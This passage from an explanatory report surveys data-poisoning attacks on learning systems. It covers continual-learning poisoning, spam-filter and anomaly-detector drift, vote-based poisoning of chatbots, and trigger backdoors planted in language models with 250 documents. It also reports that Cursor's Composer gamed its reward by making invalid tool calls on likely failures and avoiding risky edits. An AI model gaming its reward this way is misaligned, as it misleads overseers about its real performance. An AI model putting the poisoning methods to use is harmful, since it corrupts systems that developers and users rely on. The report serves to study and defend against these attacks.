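The cautious attacker reduced accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 42.2%, well below the result with random noise. A victim who tested the network on clean images and knew roughly what accuracy to expect would see that something was wrong.

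Abbasi and colleagues repeated the tests with five protection methods and three image datasets. Poisoning increased forgetting in every case, but the pattern was less regular than in the EWC results. At the larger bound, the cautious attacker caused more forgetting than the reckless one in six of the fifteen combinations. This should never happen if the attacks are calculated exactly, because the reckless attacker's only goal is to cause forgetting. With one method on CIFAR-100, random noise (−25.5) did more harm than the reckless attacker (−21.6). These differences may come from the shortcut in the calculation or from chance, and the paper gives no error ranges for these figures.

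Increasing λ, the strength of the EWC penalty, did not stop the attack in tests by Abbasi and colleagues. The attack increased forgetting at every value they tried, even though the attacker did not know which one the victim had chosen. Very high values weakened the attack slightly but made the network much worse overall, because they also prevented it from learning legitimate new material, as λ = 10 did in the two-weight network.

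Other tests examined whether an attacker needs the original training data. Reconstructed images worked about as well as genuine ones, with both causing 28 to 29 points of forgetting, and a cruder reconstruction still caused 23.6 points. Deleting old training data therefore gives little protection if an attacker has the model's weights.

The attack also worked when only some of a task's images were poisoned, although forgetting increased with the share poisoned. When the researchers split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, poisoning the tenth task raised forgetting from 1.4 to 17.5 points, and poisoning the twentieth raised it from 2.2 to 14.0. They attribute the smaller increase at the twentieth task to the poison making up less of all the data the network had seen. But the network no longer had access to most of that data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

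### Ordinary blur as poison

Pawlak and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less access. The attacker has only the data for one task, without the model's weights, examples from other tasks, or knowledge of when the developer will use the data. It applies standard image effects, such as blur, rather than designing noise, and leaves the labels correct.

The simpler attack blurs every image in the task, while the other, which Pawlak and colleagues call a bait attack, blurs only half of the classes. With the bait attack, the network can tell the classes apart partly by sharpness, without learning what the objects look like. When later tested on clean images, it almost never predicts the classes that were blurred and predicts the sharp ones far too often, including for objects from other tasks.

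The researchers poisoned the third of five tasks in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They compared training on the tasks in sequence with joint training, in which the network learns from all the data together. The table shows how much final accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with clean training.

| Training method | Blurred classes in the task | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
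|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | All | −93.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −18.2 |
| Joint training | Half | −47.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −9.3 |
| Learning without forgetting | All | −10.3 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | Half | −8.3 | −18.5 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| EWC | All | −15.8 | +3.4 | +5.5 | +0.4 |
| EWC | Half | −3.3 | −7.9 | +0.9 | −3.4 |

With joint training, the damage stayed within the poisoned classes. Under the Learning without Forgetting method, the bait attack harmed the other tasks more than the poisoned one, lowering accuracy on earlier tasks from 62.3% to 43.8% and on later tasks from 63.9% to 50.2%. The harm to later tasks stands out because the other attacks target only what a network has already learned.

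Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning does more damage when a network learns tasks in sequence than when it learns them jointly. Their conclusion holds for the tasks that the attacker did not touch, but not always for the network as a whole. When every image in the poisoned task was blurred, joint training lost 18.2 points overall, while learning without forgetting, a sequential method, lost only 2.7. The jointly trained network had probably learned that only blurred pictures belonged to the task's two classes, so it assigned sharp ones to other classes.

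The attacks harmed EWC much less, and some of its scores even improved. But its accuracy had little room to fall, since it ended at only 18.2% with clean data, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, where EWC worked better, the attacks lowered its overall accuracy from 33.9% to between 30.8% and 32.9%. Learning without forgetting lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, falling from 48.8% to 39.1% when every image in the task was blurred.

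A practical weakness of the attack is that it must alter nearly all of the images it targets. Blurring 80% of the images in half of the classes was much less effective than blurring every image in those classes. Mild blur did almost nothing, and mixing five effects did less harm than using one.

A developer could easily miss the attack. Developers often test a network on examples held back from the new data, and if the data is poisoned, those examples are too. In the experiments, accuracy on these examples looked reasonable, but accuracy on clean images was far lower. This could also help BrainWash's cautious attacker, whose effect on the new task is obvious only in a test with clean images.

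A stronger protection setting did not solve the problem here either. In a test with the learning-without-forgetting method, raising the setting from 1 to 10 reduced the harm to later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points. But it increased the harm to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points, because the network retained more of what it had learned from those tasks and so could lose more.

Storing old examples worked much better. When the network could replay 2,000 real images from earlier tasks, the attack damaged only the poisoned task, as in joint training. Pawlak and colleagues warn that this result depends on an unrealistic guarantee that the images already stored are clean, which holds here because their attacker poisons only one task. An attacker who had poisoned earlier tasks could also have put bad examples in the store.

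### From small image networks to deployed systems

The attacks are easier to compare by what the attacker needs than by how much damage they do, because the networks, data and measures differ.

| Attack | Data the attacker changes | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues | Nearly all images in the targeted classes of one task | None | Works poorly if the system replays clean old images |
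| Umer and colleagues | 1% of one or more later tasks | None | A trigger on the inputs in use |
| Kang and colleagues | Part of the current task | Enough knowledge to build similar networks | The system must use generated replay |
| Liu and Ditzler | 1% to 5% of the last two tasks | From none to full | Examples of the target task |
| Li and Ditzler | 5% to 20% of the later tasks | Full | Examples of the target task |
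| Abbasi and colleagues | Up to all of the next task | A copy of the weights | Advance access to the next task's data |
| Guo and colleagues | A small share, through altered code or training | Control of the code or of one task's training | A trigger on the inputs in use |

BrainWash in its tested form requires the model's weights, so it can't be used against closed commercial models, whose weights are secret. Open-weight models are more exposed because an attacker can download the same weights a company starts from when it trains the model further on its own data. The attacker would still have to get poisoned examples into that data before training began, and BrainWash would be less accurate if the company had already changed the weights.

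The experiments also have unusually clear boundaries between tasks. The network gets all the data for one task at once and trains on nothing else. In several tests, including those of BrainWash, the network is even told which task a test image belongs to. Fine-tuning a model on one supplier's dataset is closer to this vulnerable case of training on one task at a time, while updating a model every week on a mixture of old and new data is closer to joint training, where Pawlak and colleagues found no harm beyond the poisoned classes.

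Except for some backdoors that Guo and colleagues triggered with words, the attacks targeted small images, and the networks were tiny by 2026 standards. The methods that add faint noise do not transfer directly to text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but must replace a whole word. Language models still have the underlying weakness. Clemente and colleagues' contradictory facts made GPT-2 Small forget most of the unrelated facts it had learned, even though nobody had chosen the contradictions to maximize forgetting. An attacker who could choose the text might do the same damage with fewer examples, but the image experiments cannot show how many fewer.

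## Corrupting systems that learn from live data and user feedback

A developer who trains a model in separate stages can examine each dataset before using it. Developers have less time to do this for products that learn from live data, because these products train on data from their users, sometimes within hours of receiving it. This also means an attacker can poison such a system just by using it.

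### Products that keep learning

Spam filters were among the first products of this kind. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation would retrain it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. Software that detects network intruders also needs regular retraining, because normal traffic keeps changing. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, give recommendation systems as another example, since many refine their models with user feedback.

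Language models that learn this way are newer and rarer. The code editor Cursor has two. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes an hour and a half to two hours. They write that most other providers release a new model every few months. They mention no tests before each release.

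*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was turning users' responses into rewards to train Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions. Before a release, Cursor runs automated tests on the new weights to check that nothing has become significantly worse.

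Mistakes in the rewards changed Composer's behaviour even without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and corrected the reward.

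RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method Cursor uses, which counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting an AI system, but it is unclear whether they changed its weights. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Some of the tweets were racist or antisemitic.

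Peter Lee apologised for Tay's behaviour on Microsoft's behalf in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld reported at the time that he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases and that Tay had then learned them. Tay's website encouraged this belief by claiming that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it, a claim quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

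Tay is weak evidence that users can corrupt a network's weights, because Microsoft has not explained what produced the offensive tweets. A model with fixed weights can repeat a phrase on command, so some of the tweets would have required no learning. Tay's software may also have saved users' phrases as text and reused them, or retrained the model on conversations during the 16 hours it was online. Some replies may even have been scripted, since Tay gave almost identical answers when people asked about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

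### Flooding a spam filter

The evidence from SpamBayes is much clearer, because Nelson and colleagues knew exactly how it learned. The filter gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

word score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter also moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then classifies an email by combining its most informative scores.

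Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "stethoscope" appears in five legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker sends 101 emails that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now appears in about 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.95. The same attack changes a common word's score less. If "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23.

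Nelson and colleagues put tens of thousands of words into every attack email, which raised the spam scores of all those words at once. The most effective practical version used 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because these included slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000 (1%), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker did not need any wrong labels, because the attack emails really were spam.

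The 1% figure understates the attack's size. According to Nelson and colleagues, 204 of these emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so 101 of them would have supplied about three quarters of the words in the training set. Because SpamBayes learns from words, limiting the length of emails from one sender would have been more useful than limiting their number.

A smaller attack can block a particular message. In the researchers' example, a contractor stops a customer from receiving a competitor's bid by sending spam that names the competitor, its products and its employees. To test this, the researchers added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The user would see little sign of the attack in the rest of their mail.

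### Gradual drift

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags anything too different. If it keeps updating its idea of normal, an attacker can move that idea a little at a time. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far it can move for a simple detector. The detector represents each input as a point and keeps a running average of the points, called the centre. It accepts any new point within a fixed distance of the centre, the radius, and then updates:

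new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre) ÷ n

The number n controls how much past data affects the detector. When n is 100, this is the same rule that moved the single probability 1% of the way towards each new label.

The attacker's best move is to send a point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack it wants to hide. The detector accepts the point, and the centre moves by one nth of a radius. The edge moves with it, so the attacker can do the same again. If the attacker sends all the data, the distance after i points, measured in radii, is:

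distance = i ÷ n

A detector that keeps all its past data is much harder to move, because each new point has less effect than the one before. If it starts with n clean points, the distance it moves after i attack points is at most the natural logarithm of 1 + i ÷ n. The table shows how many points an attacker would need when n is 1,000.

| Distance to move the centre | Fixed memory | Remembers everything |
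|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | At least 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | At least 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | At least 147,000 |

A detector that never discards old data also becomes very slow to adapt to real changes in traffic. As a compromise, Kloft and Laskov tested a rule in which each new point replaces the most similar stored one. They expected this to preserve the variety of the stored data and make the attack harder. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and with high-dimensional data it moved even faster than under the simpler rule.

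These results assume that the attacker supplies all the data. When honest traffic also arrives, it pulls the centre back. If the attacker's share of the points is s, the centre moves on average by this amount for each new point:

average movement = (s − (1 − s) × distance) ÷ n

The first term is the attacker's push and the second is the pull of honest traffic, which gets stronger as the centre moves away. They balance at a distance of s ÷ (1 − s). With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by only a ninth of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. With half the traffic the limit is one radius, and with 80% it is four. The detector's memory affects how quickly the centre approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. With 10% of the traffic and n at 1,000, the centre covers 95% of the distance in about 3,300 points.

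The limit assumes that the average of honest traffic stays where it was and that the detector keeps accepting all of it. Kloft and Laskov call the second assumption artificial and drop it later in their analysis. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject honest traffic, which then no longer pulls the centre back. These false alarms would also warn the operator, and Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker who has to keep them below a set level can do much less damage.

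*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested drift with traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector learns the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together, then flags traffic that doesn't fit. An attacker who plans to overwhelm a target with traffic in a week's time spends the week adding meaningless traffic of varying volume along the same route, so the detector learns that large swings there are normal.

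After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the later attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective method added traffic when the route was already busy, so the attacker had to observe the traffic at the compromised site. A slower version, which increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection.

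The slow version also used more traffic, about 16% by the third week if each increase builds on the last, which may explain its greater success. The slow version's main advantage is that each week looks only slightly different from the one before. A year later, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented a defence for the same kind of detector.

### Delayed damage

Gradual drift usually produces detectable signs, such as falling accuracy. Pang and colleagues designed an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged while making the network extremely sensitive to one later batch of data. Operators who monitor accuracy therefore have no reason to stop training until after that batch has damaged the network.

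Two networks can give the same answers but react very differently to further training. Suppose each network's output is the product of two weights. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both output 1. Each then takes one training step on a harmless example with a target of 0.9, at a learning rate of 0.1. In the first network, both weights fall to 0.99 and the output falls to 0.98. In the second, the gradient for the small weight is 100 times larger than for the big one, and the step takes the small weight from 0.1 to 0, which makes the output 0.

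In a real network, the attacker also has to choose the direction of the final step. By the formula for a single training step, the final batch raises the loss on ordinary data when its gradient has a negative dot product with the gradient on that data. The attacker therefore looks for small changes to the earlier images that make this dot product as negative as possible while keeping the current loss low. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the attack over many updates helps the attacker avoid obvious changes to any one image. But the attacker has to see the model's current weights at every step, which few outsiders can do.

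Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 photographs in two settings. In a simulation of online learning, the attacker could only alter images. A clean final batch lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points after the preparation but raised it by 0.7 points without the preparation. Altering images alone lowered accuracy by at most 11.0 points. A drop of 12.0 points required changing the optimizer's settings, which someone who only supplies data can't do. When the attacker controlled 10% of the data, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

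The most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their weight updates to a central server. The attacker could alter these updates. After 1,000 preparatory steps, accuracy was 82.1%, close to its original level, but one clean final batch cut it to 27.7%. The preparation made up less than 5% of the model's training, although during it the attacker controlled everything the model learned from.

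Limiting the size of each update helps, though less than it does against direct poisoning, a simpler attack that uses one strongly harmful batch with no preparation. The table shows accuracy after the final batch when the software shrank any update above a certain size.

| Largest update allowed | Direct poisoning | Delayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
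| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

The strictest limit stopped nearly all the damage, but Pang and colleagues found that such limits also slow ordinary learning. They measured accuracy immediately after the final step, so these figures do not show how quickly training on clean data would repair the model. A developer who had saved the earlier weights might be able to restore the model within minutes.

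### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation needs no labels or votes, so sending an input can change the model. One common method adjusts the network to the average of the inputs it is processing. This helps when, for example, every camera image has become darker, because subtracting the average removes the change.

Adapting to each batch also lets one input affect the answers to others. Suppose four images produce the internal signals 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the network assigns an image to a class if its signal is above the average, which is 5. The third image, at 6, is in the class. If an attacker replaces the first image with one that produces 22, the average rises to 10 and the third image is no longer in the class, although nobody altered it. In a batch of 200, the same replacement would raise the average by only 0.1. The system is most exposed when it adapts to small batches that mix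 inputs from different people.

Another method updates the weights to make the network more confident in its predictions. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 55%, the update raises that probability, much as training on a wrong label would. An attacker could send images that the network narrowly misclassifies. Because the network uses the same weights for every image, the updates could then worsen its predictions on ordinary images.

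An attacker would need the network's current weights and the other images in the batch to calculate the most harmful input. A user of a shared online service normally has neither, so they would have to prepare images on a substitute network and could not control what arrived before or after them. White-box experiments, which assume full access, may therefore greatly overstate the danger from an ordinary user. The operator can also restore the original weights after every batch, which prevents damage from building up but also discards useful adaptation.

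### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Chatbot users can influence which answers a model produces and then vote on them, though they can't write the answers a developer trains on. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such prompts and votes are enough to teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker asks the model to respond at random with either a true statement or a false one, and votes for the false one whenever it appears. The developer later trains the model to make popular answers more likely, which changes the model for every user.

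The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 examples of feedback. The attacker supplied 200 of these and the rest came from a public dataset. One false claim was that an animal called a wag exists. The model chose such claims in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the attack.

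The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer without being shown the false claim. In ordinary tests with up to 5,000 examples, it went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. Even when the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 examples, only 16% of the open-ended answers contained the false claim. A model's choice of a false statement from two options is therefore poor evidence that it would repeat the statement to users.

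Insecure code was easier to teach than the false animal. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to write the code with and without the check and only had to change its preference, whereas it had to learn the false animal from nothing. This makes coding assistants a more worrying target than chatbots that answer factual questions, since a programmer may not notice the missing check.

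In a test with false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The model chose the false news 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. According to the researchers, the gradients from ordinary feedback don't cancel the false claim because they are mostly unrelated to it. Votes on recipes or poems don't correct a false claim about the stock market, whereas honest traffic always pulled Kloft and Laskov's detector back to the centre. The attacker had 1% of the feedback overall but probably nearly all of the feedback on that subject.

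Much remains uncertain about commercial chatbots, because Hillel and colleagues trained only small open models and did not test the filters a large company might apply, such as a limit on votes from one account. With direct preference optimization, another common training method, the effect was only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main result, which seems to overstate it. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of samples when asked in the same way, so a stronger model doesn't prevent the first step, but this doesn't show how training on the votes would affect GPT-5.

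The Tab model's reward can be used to estimate how much of the feedback attackers might have to supply to corrupt a live product. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25, so the model should show a suggestion if people accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept an insecure suggestion 10% of the time. Attackers who always accept it would raise the overall acceptance rate above 25% if they accounted for more than a sixth of the times it was shown.

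Tab receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests in each training cycle, and a sixth of those is far more than most attackers could control. But if the insecure suggestion appeared only 600 times in a cycle, about 100 acceptances would be enough to change its average reward. It is unclear whether so few examples could noticeably change the weights. Jackson and colleagues describe the rewards for Composer as so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Neither of Cursor's accounts reports a deliberate attack.

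### Checks and recovery

The longer the interval between checks, the more damage can build up unnoticed. In the simple anomaly detector with n = 1,000, an attacker who sends all the data can move the centre by a tenth of a radius in 100 points. An operator who checks every 100 points and restores the original centre whenever it has moved that far can keep the attacker from getting much further. If the operator checks only every 5,000 points, the centre could move five radii before the next check.

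The check must also compare the system with a fixed reference. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, an attacker can keep each change just below the alarm level. For example, a model released every five hours has about 33 releases a week. If each could lose 0.2 points of accuracy unnoticed, the model could lose more than six points in a week. A fixed reference helps only if the test covers what the attacker changed, and the general-knowledge test in the voting experiment did not cover it.

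Once an attack stops, clean data repairs the detector at a predictable rate. With n at 1,000, about 700 honest points halve the error, which might take seconds on a busy network. A chatbot's false claim about an obscure subject could last much longer, because honest users may never ask about it. Training on other subjects may not remove the claim either, since such training left in place the invented stories that Sun and colleagues planted in a language model.

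## Flooding the web with false text to damage large language models

Developers train each new language model largely on text from the web, where anyone can publish a page. Someone who wants to damage future models could flood the web with false text, but the text would usually take months to have any effect, and much of it would never reach a model.

### From a web page to a model's weights

A page can affect a model only after a crawler, which is software that visits websites and saves their contents, finds it. An attacker can make this more likely by editing a site that developers already collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

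The developer then filters the collected pages. Simple rules remove pages that are mostly menus, random characters or text in an unwanted language, and a classifier may rate the rest for quality. These filters catch a lot of spam, but they don't check facts, so a fluent false article can pass as easily as a true one.

Deduplication removes pages that are identical or nearly identical to others. If an attacker posts one article a million times, only one copy may remain, while a thousand differently worded articles may all survive.

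Finally, the developer mixes web pages with books, code and other sources in chosen proportions. If web pages make up half of the mixture, a flood of new pages can only displace other web pages. The developer may also train on only a sample of the remaining pages. Suppose the crawler finds half of an attacker's pages, the filters keep a quarter of those, and the sample includes half of the rest. One page in 16 is then used in training, so the attacker has to publish about 4,000 pages to get 250 included. By contrast, developers often repeat trusted sources several times during training, along with any false passages they contain.

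Anthropic considers getting pages into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of pages they need. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They used about 20 tokens per weight, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

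The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. In this experiment, an increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

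The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. An attacker would still have to get the trigger into the model's input, which Anthropic suggests they might do by placing it on websites that the model retrieves. The experiment planted a narrow backdoor, and it does not show that 250 documents can make a model less accurate or less capable in general. Some coverage does not make this difference clear. *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, an article on the Croatian news site 24sata, describes activists who say that a relatively small amount of malicious data can spoil a model, and then presents the study as serious research behind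 the idea.

The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test crawling, filtering or deduplication. A filter that removes random text might have caught many of these documents.

Other tests gave similar results with backdoors more useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. In another test, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse all others. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

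### Why larger models did not need more poison

Training on clean text does little to undo what a network learns about a rare trigger. In the simplest case, the network has one weight that responds only to the trigger. On clean text the input to that weight is zero, so its gradient is also zero and the weight doesn't move. Suppose each poisoned document moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance towards the value the attacker wants. The weight covers 63% of the distance after 100 poisoned documents and 92% after 250, however many clean documents come in between.

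The effect of a false statement about a familiar subject depends on the share of examples that are false, as it did with the mislabelled photograph of a cat. An attacker who wants every future model to call Paris the capital of Germany would need more false pages as training sets grow, because larger sets contain more pages that give the right answer.

Real networks have no weight reserved for a trigger, so clean training weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. A larger model is trained on more clean text between poisoned documents, so it should forget more. But larger models also learn from fewer examples. The researchers suggest that these effects may roughly cancel out, though they did not test them separately.

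They also suspect that whether the model learns the backdoor depends on how many training steps include some poison. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents were spread so thinly that most probably fell in separate batches.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in models larger than 13 billion weights or applies to more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They cite an earlier experiment in which gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of later training, but there the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data. That share of the 13-billion-weight model's data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of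 the size used in Anthropic's study.

### False medical articles

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested whether false text could damage a language model without a trigger. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. The Pile, a large public training dataset, contained over 14 million references to these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects, much as false facts in earlier experiments also affected answers to other questions.

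The researchers then reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning.

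These numbers are hard to interpret because the news coverage doesn't report how often an unpoisoned model made the same mistakes. It also doesn't make clear whether the 4.8% increase is relative or in percentage points. If an unpoisoned model gave harmful answers to 20% of the questions, the poisoned model's rate could be 21% or about 25%. Either would be serious in medicine. But Tangermann's headline claim that "the whole thing becomes compromised" greatly exaggerates the damage, since the poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks. That result is also worrying for developers, because the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

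NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This appears to be a mistake, because the other accounts describe models trained on altered copies of the Pile, and the researchers only estimated what an attack on LLaMA 2 would require.

By that estimate, poisoning a version of LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles and cost under $100. Both the token and article counts are 20 times those in the experiment, which used 100 billion tokens and 2,000 false articles. The estimate therefore assumes that the damage depends on the share of false text, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered for their backdoors. An experiment that kept the number of false articles fixed while adding clean text could show which applies to medical facts. The share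 seems likely to matter more here, because the true articles on a topic contradict the false ones.

According to TechSpot, the errors persisted after changes to the prompt and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. The researchers instead checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers and that 81.3% of its warnings were correct. The false knowledge stayed in the weights, so an operator would have to keep the check running for as long as people used the model.

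### Training on low-quality posts

Text doesn't have to be false to make a model worse. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether something similar happens to language models. They took four finished models, with half a billion to 8 billion weights, trained them further on posts from Twitter (now X), and then instruction-tuned each one.

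The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by whether they were superficial or sensational, and it agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

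Defining junk by engagement produced the larger effects. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained on different mixtures of junk and comparison posts. The science questions come from school exams, and the model could reason in writing before answering them. For harmful requests, a higher score means a less safe model.

| Training posts | Science questions | Understanding long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
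|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| All junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Some of the harm came from training on posts of any kind, since even the long, unpopular ones lowered the model's scores. Replacing a fifth of them with junk did almost no further damage. When junk was defined by quality, training only on junk lowered the model's science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but training on a mixture with 80% junk raised it slightly, to 77.6. Someone trying to damage a model by flooding the web would therefore need a great deal of junk. In the worst cases here, the model trained only on junk for a while, whereas in pre-training the junk would be mixed with a great deal of other text.

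The most common failure was answering without any reasoning, which accounted for 84% of the junk-trained model's wrong answers on the science questions. Training on short posts may have taught the model to write short answers, and this may explain some of the lost points. But length wasn't the only cause. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, junk lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. They did not establish which feature of popular posts causes the damage.

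After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, the junk-trained model skipped its reasoning roughly as rarely as the original model did. When it had to criticise its own answers, it made even more mistakes. The improvement with GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence that the original ability had survived, because the stronger model's comments could have supplied some of the missing reasoning.

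Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the weights with up to 50,000 examples of instruction tuning, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The gap to the original model shrank from 22.9 points to 9 on long texts, from 27.4 to 17.4 on harmful requests, and only from 20.0 to 17.3 on science questions. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less. Both amounts are small for models originally trained on trillions of tokens, so the damage may not be permanent.

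### Campaigns to poison AI models

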